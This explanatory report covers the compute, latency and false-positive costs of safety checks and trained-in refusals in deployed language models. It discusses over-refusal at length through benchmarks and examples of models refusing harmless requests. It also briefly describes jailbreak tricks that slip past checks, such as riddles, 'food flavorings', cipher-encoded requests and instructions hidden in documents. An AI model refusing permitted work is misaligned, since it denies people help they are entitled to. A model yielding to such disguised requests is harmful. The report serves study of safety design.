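# What Layered Safety Checks Cost in Deployed Language Model Systems

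## What the checks are and how their costs are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Companies that offer these models to the public usually add separate software that reads what users send and what the model writes back, and that can stop an exchange the model would have let through. A safety check is any automated step outside the main model's own answer that decides whether a request or a response may pass. Trained-in safety is safe behaviour that comes from the main model's training, with no separate system at run time.

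Safety checks vary widely in size. Some are lists of rules that match forbidden patterns in text. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes text. A guard model is a separate language model or classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and it may have billions of parameters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that a probe attached to a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a small guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

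Every added check uses computing power, may make the user wait, and blocks some people who did nothing wrong. Companies publish figures on these effects but seldom in a common form, so a comparison has to start with where each check runs in the system and what each figure measures.

### The path of one message

When a user types a question into a chatbot, an input check can read it before the main model does and block it, let it through or hand it to a more careful check. If the question passes, the main model writes an answer or refuses to. An output check reads the answer, either once it is complete or in pieces as the model writes it. After the user has the answer, slower systems and human reviewers may go over the conversation again.

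Later review cannot stop an answer from reaching the user, but it has more time and computing power than live checks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the company's offline monitoring can outperform its live classifiers for this reason. The company uses this monitoring to find jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 also lists enforcement against individual users and access based on trust, both of which apply beyond a single message.

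A check can miss an attack if it reads only part of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had the model write about dangerous chemicals in riddles, or call them "food flavorings". An output check that read only the answer could miss these, so Anthropic moved to a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. An input check can miss instructions that an attacker hides in web pages or documents the model opens, because the user never typed that text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this case with invented rates. The model alone lets through 80% of hidden instructions, an input check lowers that only to 76%, and an output check lowers it to 42%.

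Trained-in safety acts at most of the same points as the checks. The model can decline a request when it arrives. While writing, it can leave out the dangerous part of an answer and give the rest, whereas a check usually has to pass or block the whole answer. The model also reads documents that the input check never saw. Training has no direct counterpart to later review, although developers can use what reviewers find when they train the next version. The two kinds of safety can also work together. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model so that it can refuse more broadly when a user has been flagged by OpenAI as potentially high risk.

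A refusal in a deployed system can therefore come from several places, and users often cannot tell which. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter called Jev, sorts prompts by where they stopped: at the input filter, at the model's own refusal, at the output filter, or nowhere. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of 720 prompts labeled "harmful", compared with 17 when the input filter was on. On a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, the filter blocked 24 and the model refused another three, so the filter caused most of the wrongful refusals. Even these small counts need care, because a keyword detector counted the model's refusals. In the run without the filter, it counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

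Published tests often cover only one part of the system. OpenAI notes that its production-style evaluations for GPT-5.4 Thinking measure the model's behaviour and leave out the other layers. A low rate of harmful answers in such a test doesn't show how often the surrounding checks block ordinary users.

### The lines of the account

The account for a deployment has six lines: one-off cost, compute per exchange, latency, false positives, user experience, and harm still missed.

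One-off cost covers the data, the training and the red-teaming, in which people try to break the system before or soon after release. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and Anthropic's bug bounty offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak that works across many questions. The cost is not strictly one-off, because companies pay much of it again with each new version. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes staff spending several weeks rewriting the rules behind one classifier, consulting experts, making new training data and retraining it. Unlike the other costs, this one does not grow with traffic, so the amount per exchange depends on how many exchanges share it. A million dollars is a tenth of a cent per exchange over a billion exchanges, but ten dollars per exchange over a hundred thousand.

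The running cost of safety checks is the compute they use per exchange, usually measured as compute overhead, a percentage of the compute used to run the main model. The same guard model therefore has a larger overhead when the main model is smaller. Percentages can also mislead because developers sometimes state them relative to an earlier safety system instead of the main model. The running cost depends heavily on the type of check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models that need graphics processors with older kinds of text classifier that run on ordinary processors. The cheapest guard model based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, cost 45 times as much per request as the simplest classifier.

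Latency is waiting time. Chatbot users most notice the time to first token, which is the wait before the answer starts to appear. According to Majhi and colleagues, a guard model adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds per request.

A false positive is a harmless request or response that a check flags. When the main model itself declines a harmless request, the term is over-refusal. A developer can retune a classifier in days but may have to retrain a model to change its refusals. Users do not see the difference, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) counts any harmless prompt that gets no answer as a false refusal, whatever stopped it. People can also disagree about what counts as an error. Anthropic deliberately sets its biology classifier to block some content that is very likely benign, as a safety margin. For the company, these blocks show the classifier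 working as intended, but for the person who asked they are false positives, and the account treats them that way.

User experience depends on what the system does after a check flags a request. A refusal leaves the user without an answer. A fallback sends the request to a less capable model, whose answer may be just as good if the question is easy. Two systems with the same false-positive rate can therefore affect users very differently.

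The last line, harm still missed, is based on misses, which are harmful requests or responses that a check lets through. The number of misses depends on what counts as stopping something. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. Some of these checks can return "review", which hands the action to a human. One of them missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it does not. The larger figure is the right one for a deployment with no human reviewer on duty.

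### Cascades and independent blockers

Developers can combine checks in two basic ways. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious traffic to a second stage, which uses more compute and makes the decision. With independent blockers, several checks run on the same traffic, and any one of them can block it. "Independent" here means that each check can block without the others; their errors may or may not be statistically independent.

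*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the cascade to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images, where one layer quickly discarded most of the candidates using little computation and left the heavier computation for the doubtful ones.

Its appeal is the cost. If stage one costs c1 per exchange, stage two costs c2, and stage one sends on a share e of the traffic (the escalation rate), the average cost per exchange is

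c1 + e·c2.

In an invented example, stage one uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and escalates 6% of exchanges to stage two, which uses 20 units. The cascade averages 1 + 0.06 × 20 = 2.2 units per exchange, while running stage two alone on every exchange would use 20. If the main model uses 100 units, the cascade reduces the compute overhead from 20% to 2.2%. Running the same two checks as independent blockers would use 21 units.

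Anthropic's figures can be used to test the formula on a real system. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, stage one cost about a third as much as stage two and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. With c1 = 1 and c2 = 3, the total cost is 1.3, and stage one accounts for 77% of it, matching the share in the paper. A cheaper stage two can save little, so further savings have to come from stage one, where the researchers used a probe in their next design.

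The escalation rate is not a fixed property of the first stage. It depends on the threshold and on the traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026)

 pairs a classifier of 147 million parameters with a guard model of 8 billion and tries several thresholds on a public benchmark. At one setting, *GLiNER Guard* reports, the small classifier escalated 43% of prompts and 35% of responses. A more cautious setting raised these to 62% and 58% and also raised the accuracy scores. In the invented case above, an escalation rate of 62% would lift the cost from 2.2 units to 13.4. Benchmarks contain far more harmful and borderline material than ordinary traffic does, so an escalation rate from a benchmark will usually overstate the cost of a deployment.

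Latency depends on whether checks run in series or in parallel. The times of checks run in series add up, while checks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. Writer, a company that sells language model tools to businesses, documents both options for checking a request. If the check runs first, the total time is the check's time plus the model's. If the two run in parallel, the user waits longer only when the check is slower than the model. Suppose the model needs 600 milliseconds to produce its first token and the check needs 400. The user waits 1,000 milliseconds in series and 600 in parallel. Running in parallel wastes some of the main model's work on requests that the check then blocks, but this matters little when blocks are rare.

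The average delay of a cascade can obscure how long users actually wait. If the first stage takes 20 milliseconds, the second takes 400, and 6% of requests are escalated, the average delay is 44 milliseconds, but most users wait 20 and the rest wait 420. Output checks are harder to run while the model is working, because they need text to read. The default mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* holds back pieces of the answer until the check has finished.

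A cascade blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it, and lets a harmful one through if either stage misses it. Independent blockers stop a harmless exchange if any of them flags it, and let a harmful one through only if all of them miss it. In the table, f1 and f2 are the two checks' false-positive rates, m1 and m2 their miss rates, and l1 and l2 their delays. Errors "coincide" when the check with fewer errors fails only where the other fails too.

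| | Cascade | Two independent blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per exchange | c1 + e·c2 | c1 + c2 |
| Latency | l1, or l1 + l2 if escalated | l1 + l2 in series; the larger of the two in parallel |
| False positives, errors independent | f1·f2 | f1 + f2 − f1·f2 |
| False positives, errors coincide | the smaller of f1 and f2 | the larger of f1 and f2 |
| Misses, errors independent | m1 + m2 − m1·m2 | m1·m2 |
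| Misses, errors coincide | the larger of m1 and m2 | the smaller of m1 and m2 |

Suppose that stage one of the invented cascade misses 3% of harmful exchanges and stage two misses 5% of those that reach it. Of 1,000 harmful exchanges, stage one misses 30, and stage two misses 48.5 of the remaining 970. The cascade saves compute but misses 7.85% of harmful exchanges, compared with the 5% that stage two would miss if it checked every exchange with the same accuracy. The difference is smaller if stage two would also have missed the exchanges that stage one missed.

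A cascade can lose much more accuracy when the traffic changes. Majhi and colleagues built one with three stages: pattern rules, a classifier running on a CPU, and a small model running on a GPU. On familiar traffic, the middle stage settled 80% of prompts almost as accurately as the best classifiers. On attacks from sources it had not seen in training, it labelled 72% harmless with high confidence. Those attacks never reached the last stage, so even a perfect last stage could not have stopped them.

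Two blockers might each have a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, together they block about 1% of harmless traffic and miss 1% of harmful traffic. If their errors coincide, they block 0.5% of harmless traffic and still miss 10% of harmful traffic, so the second check doubles the computation without catching anything more.

Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for two checks that read the same input. If they fail at rates p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail together at the rate

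p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

For two miss rates of 10% this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. Yang's measurements suggest ρ might be about 0.43, the median correlation between pairs of language models judging agent actions when a referral to a human counted as a miss. With that value, the invented blockers would together miss 4.9%, about five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. If their false positives were equally correlated, the share of harmless traffic they block would fall only from 1% to about 0.8%.

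Checks work better together when they use different methods. In Yang's data, counting referrals as catches, two judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. A layer of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the predicted 1.4%. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear gain. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found at Anthropic that a probe and a guard model made more independent errors than two guard models did. But Yang's test had no attacker adapting to the checks, and independence is of little use if a check is weak. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in an unfamiliar cloud-computing setting.

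False positives can also exceed what the formulas predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 harmless prompts through seven layers of protection around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. When they tested each layer separately, at least one layer led to a refusal on 60 prompts. If the layers' errors had been independent, the expected number would have been 81. The full system refused 83, including 23 that were not refused in any single-layer test. Two of the layers changed what the main model received, one by adding a cautious instruction and the other by scrambling characters in copies of the prompt, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Few companies would deploy a system that refuses this much, but the result is a good reason to measure the whole system as well as each layer.

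### What a flag rate measures

Most traffic to a public chatbot is harmless, and this changes what a flag means. The base rate, b, is the share of traffic that is in fact harmful. With a miss rate m and a false-positive rate f for the whole system, the share of flags that are correct is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)·f].

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and stage two of the invented cascade wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it. About 6% of harmless exchanges reach stage two, so the cascade's false-positive rate is 0.06%. Out of a million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and the cascade flags 92 of them. It also flags about 600 harmless ones, so only 13% of its flags are correct. If one exchange in 100 were harmful, 94% of the flags from the same checks would be correct.

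At the lower base rate and with independent errors, the two independent blockers would catch 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges and block almost 10,000 harmless ones. They would stop seven more harmful exchanges than the cascade and block about 9,400 more harmless ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful exchange than to block a harmless one.

The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a check flags, rightly or wrongly, or b(1 − m) + (1 − b)·f. Companies can read it from their logs. To find the false-positive rate, they would have to establish which flagged exchanges were harmless, which takes human review and some judgement. The two rates are close when harmful traffic is very rare, and they are equal on a test set that contains only harmless material. They can diverge quickly as harmful traffic becomes more common. In the example, moving from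 one harmful exchange in 10,000 to one in 100 raises the flag rate from 0.07% to almost 1%, while the false-positive rate stays at 0.06%. Someone who looked only at the flag rate could mistake a wave of attacks for a check that had become much stricter.

Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic for Anthropic's later system, and define it as the proportion of queries refused. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, and lower if some of the refused queries were harmful. The flag rate is different from the escalation rate. The system's first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so fewer than one escalation in 100 ended in a refusal.

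Rates also differ in whether they count queries or sessions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in a newsletter on AI, quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions with the model Claude Fable 5 involved no fallback, which means fewer than 5% were affected. A session contains many queries and counts as affected if even one is flagged, so this figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries. If every session had ten queries and 5% of sessions were affected, between 0.5% and 5% of queries would be flagged, depending on whether one query or all ten were flagged in each affected session.

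The difference is even larger when flags are counted per user. If 0.5% of queries were flagged at random, about 5% of ten-query sessions would contain a flag, and 63% of users who sent 200 queries in a month would get at least one. But flags are not random. Even when the average across all queries is low, a biology student may get several in an afternoon, while someone who asks about recipes and travel may never get one.

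## Safety trained into the model: what it costs and how over-refusal is measured

A company that ran no separate safety checks would still refuse some harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal, because its main model has been trained to refuse. Trained-in safety requires no extra system to run, and a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces. But trained-in safety adds work during training, sometimes requires extra computation before each answer, and can make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

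### Teaching a model what to refuse

Refusal training usually has two stages. Developers first fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to more requests, a grader scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

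A model trained this way has to infer the rules from examples, whereas deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches them directly. As OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains, developers start with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and train it to be helpful without any safety data. They then put the relevant part of the company's safety policy before each training request and have the model reason about the request before answering. A second model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. The developers delete the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tune the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to grade its answers.

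Nobody has to write the example reasoning by hand, which lowers the one-off cost. But the method adds cost at run time, because the model may reason about the policy before it answers. In an example OpenAI published, a user encoded a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter-substitution cipher. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the request in its reasoning, compared it with the policy and refused.

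Suppose an average exchange takes 600 tokens, and the model uses 300 extra tokens to consider the policy before answering the 2% of requests that touch a sensitive topic. The average rises by only 6 tokens, or 1%. But at 100 tokens per second, the users who sent those requests wait three seconds longer for the answer to start. That is far longer than the tens to hundreds of milliseconds that Majhi and colleagues give for a guard model.

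OpenAI reports that o1 was better than the earlier GPT-4o both at avoiding harmful answers and at answering harmless requests. Since o1 was also more capable, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a 2026 follow-up, attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model and proposes a further improvement at run time.

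Deliberative alignment also did not make refusals consistent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two questions put to o3, which the company trained with this method. Both asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to light a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. o3 fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which was worded more like a request for instructions. The paper attributes this inconsistency to o3's training, which taught it to judge what the user seemed to intend, even though intent is easy to disguise.

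Safe-completions, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, shift the judgement from the request to the answer. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, one grader scores the safety of each response, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

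r = h·s.

The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, illustrated here with invented scores for three possible responses to a risky question. A detailed answer that breaks the policy might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that omits the operational details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for the highest reward, 0.6. A grader that checked only whether the model had correctly refused would have given the bare refusal full marks.

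OpenAI had to rewrite its policy to suit the method. Its rules on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions, and now depend on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may therefore describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give usable instructions. It should still refuse if the user states a harmful purpose.

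Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, took four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. On a four-point helpfulness scale, it scored more than a point higher for openly malicious prompts but only slightly higher for harmless ones. Part of the large gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a response that offers concrete alternatives can get a 3.

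Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, gave similar results on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The remaining failures may also be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

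The method makes some answers less useful in ways that may not show up in a count of refusals. GPT-5 withheld the figures that o3 gave in answer to the first fireworks question. It instead pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist. A licensed pyrotechnician with a good reason to ask therefore gets less help from GPT-5 than from o3, even though GPT-5 does not simply end the conversation.

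OpenAI still uses safe completions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on them, with separate tests for users under 18 and for agents. Other researchers try to improve the refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

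All of these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Developers can instead remove it from the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data without text about dual-use biology.

The filter had two stages. It first checked pretraining documents against a list of keywords such as "pathogen", which cleared about 92% of them, and a small classifier then read the rest. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share for a larger model trained on the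 same text. Filtering adds no computation to each exchange with the model.

The researchers tested the models' remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The original test is easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version that hides the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version, and they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

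The effect on legitimate biology is harder to measure. O'Brien and colleagues checked that the models still knew high-school and college biology, but excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio, so the results don't show what a virologist would lose. The stricter filter removed every document that the keyword list caught, 8.4% of the pretraining set, and many of those documents were presumably harmless.

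Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals, usually within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous material. Its protection faded quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

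But filtering cannot stop a model from using dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The risk may be smaller when the text is easy to find, since an attacker could read it without the model.

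Filtering also appears not to work on harmful tendencies. Two other groups removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because those come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a readiness to help with crime, from almost anywhere. Their own evidence comes from small models with no chatbot training, so it can't show whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from related science.

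The account for the four methods looks like this:

| Method | One-off cost | Added cost per exchange | Cost to harmless users | Harm still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Examples, grading, fine-tuning | Almost none | Refusals set off by wording | Harmful requests in innocent wording |
| Deliberative alignment | The same, plus a written policy and a grader that reads it | Reasoning tokens before the answer | Longer waits on sensitive topics; some over-refusal | The same weakness, as in o3's fireworks answer |
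| Safe-completions | The same, plus a helpfulness grader | Reasoning tokens before the answer | Less detail for legitimate specialists | Unsafe answers, fewer of them severe |
| Data filtering | Under 1% of training compute | None | Weaker answers in the filtered field | Dangerous text supplied by a user or search tool; harmful tendencies |

### Skills lost to safety training

Training a model to be safe can make it worse at unrelated tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition for reasoning. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, the change is

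Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and a negative Δ is the tax.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effect of safety training on three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, for five passes over the data. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired every question with the same short piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. The other, sampled from SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that drew a harmful answer.

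| Model | GPQA: before | GPQA: DirectRefusal | GPQA: SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | Harmful answers: DirectRefusal | Harmful answers: SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

For s1.1-32B, the researchers added two mathematics benchmarks, AIME24 and MATH500. The model's average over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before reasoning training. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the SafeChain model's drop from 40% to 30% on that test is a difference of three problems, but its scores also fell on the other two tests. LIMO-32B had the worst trade-off, losing eight points on GPQA with SafeChain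 without becoming any safer.

These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would see. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on safety data without mixing in ordinary problems that could have preserved the models' other skills. They also did not fine-tune a comparison model on an equal number of short, harmless examples. DirectRefusal may have taught the models to cut their reasoning short on any topic, in which case much of the damage came from the format of the data and little from its safety content.

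The SafeChain results are also in dispute. Jiang and colleagues, who created the dataset, reported that training on it could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues did not find this improvement. In their tests, the training lowered the DeepSeek model's reasoning score by only one point. They think this may be because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so the data resembled what the model already produced. In this case, though, the training also removed few of the harmful answers.

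Later work has tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training updates the rest. The paper also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning can give a better trade-off, which suggests that short examples are not harmful in themselves. Another method, SAVeR², first trains the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

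The problem is older than reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy, but the survey notes that a slight loss remained. A separate safety check avoids this loss because it doesn't change the main model's parameters.

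### How over-refusal benchmarks work

Huang and colleagues include a question asking what the "f word" is in Spanish among their harmful prompts. Their measure counts a refusal as a success, but a translator or a language student would call it over-refusal. For any benchmark of over-refusal, someone has to decide which prompts are harmless, and a person or an automated grader has to decide which responses count as refusals.

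XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, became the standard early test of over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts, written by hand in ten groups. Some use words with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about ending a Python process. Others use violent figures of speech or ask about historical events. Another 200 prompts look similar but are unsafe, so a model can't score well by answering everything. Human annotators sorted the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when it ran with its standard instructions, and 14% without them.

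A set of 250 prompts is small and easy for developers to train on. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but are not. A language model produced them by rewriting harmful seed prompts, and a group of other models checked that the results were safe. Roughly 1,000 of them, which several leading models had refused, form a "hard" subset. The benchmark also has about 600 harmful prompts. Among the models tested, safer ones tended to over-refuse more, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. High refusal rates on the hard subset are partly a result of selecting prompts that models already refused.

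*FalseReject*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), combined the two approaches. Several language models worked against each other to produce about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, mostly for training. People labelled a separate test set. The researchers tested 29 models and still found substantial over-refusal.

For their comparison, Yuan and colleagues took prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, so the wording is natural, and used a model to sort them into harmless, dual-use and malicious. The model erred towards caution, sometimes labelling arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. These errors hide over-refusal, because wrongly refusing a mislabelled prompt looks like correct behaviour. Yuan and colleagues also graded responses on a scale, which, unlike counting refusals, can detect answers that are polite but of little use.

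### From a benchmark rate to a production rate

Prompts that look dangerous are common in these benchmarks and rare in ordinary use. If q is the share of harmless traffic that resembles the benchmark, r₁ the refusal rate on that share and r₂ the rate on everything else, the overall over-refusal rate is

q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₂.

Suppose that one harmless request in 200 resembles the benchmark, and that the model refuses 10% of those and 0.01% of the others. It then refuses about 0.06% of all harmless requests, close to the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reported for its later classifier system. A company that sells the same model to biology laboratories, where perhaps 40% of requests mention pathogens or toxins, would see a refusal rate of about 4%. The company has to measure q, the share of harmless requests that resemble the benchmark, from its own traffic, because the benchmark provides only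 r₁, the refusal rate on those requests.

Small benchmarks also can't confirm very low refusal rates. If a model answers all 250 safe prompts in XSTest, its true refusal rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a developer would need about 6,000 prompts without a refusal.

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias. These results are for the model, not the whole product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable comes with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Fable users can therefore encounter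 blocks that are separate from the model's own refusals.

According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, that model's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The card defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block". This definition excludes harmless requests that Anthropic blocks deliberately, so users could see less improvement than the comparison with Fable 5 suggests.

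Some newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably but also refuse more harmless ones. In tests of cybersecurity requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more, according to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large reduction in missed harm, but without a matching result for harmless security work, its effect on over-refusal is unknown.

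### Correcting a mistake

Fine-tuning a model to change its refusals takes little computing time. Using eight processors, Huang and colleagues needed ten minutes for DirectRefusal and about fifteen for SafeChain. In a commercial model, most of the time goes into deciding what the new behaviour should be, writing examples and testing the result. Because safety training can damage other skills, a developer that changes the model's refusals must also retest all its other skills, including coding and mathematics. After retraining a separate classifier, the developer only has to test the classifier and its effect on the system, and changing the classifier's threshold requires no training.

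The advantage of a separate check is smaller when the rules themselves are wrong. Anthropic's staff took several weeks to revise Fable 5's biology classifier, and retraining the main model would have required much of the same work.

Developers can also correct a model without retraining it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had weaknesses in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating claude.ai's system prompt, the instructions it puts before each conversation. Such a change can take effect almost at once, but it does not protect customers who build products on the model with their own instructions, and the model has to process the added text in every conversation.

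A gap in a model's own refusals can be fixed within days, and a separate check can cover it in the meantime. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the model should refuse to help evade screening. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access on October 26, 2026. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported this on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6, one of which refused every request. The versions tested shared one underlying model checkpoint, so OpenAI may have made the correction without retraining. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the gap would not have reached users.

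Mistakes in pretraining data take the longest to undo. If a filter has removed too much virology, the developer has to train the model further on the missing text or repeat the pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies hosting their own models could use a quicker remedy and give trusted users access to a database of the removed material. This works because a model trained on filtered data can still use text supplied during a conversation.

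## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: compute overhead cut from about 24% to about 1%

Anthropic's researchers first tried to make Claude more resistant to jailbreaks by fine-tuning a model on attacks that had worked, but the new refusals did not carry over reliably to other settings, for example from ordinary text to code. So in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built separate guard models to block a narrow class of content, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

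The first version of Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic considered practical increased the compute needed to run Claude by about 24%. A year later, the company reported an overhead of about 1% for a redesigned version. The papers on the two versions report compute, refusals and successful attacks at each step, so readers can see where the savings came from.

### The first system

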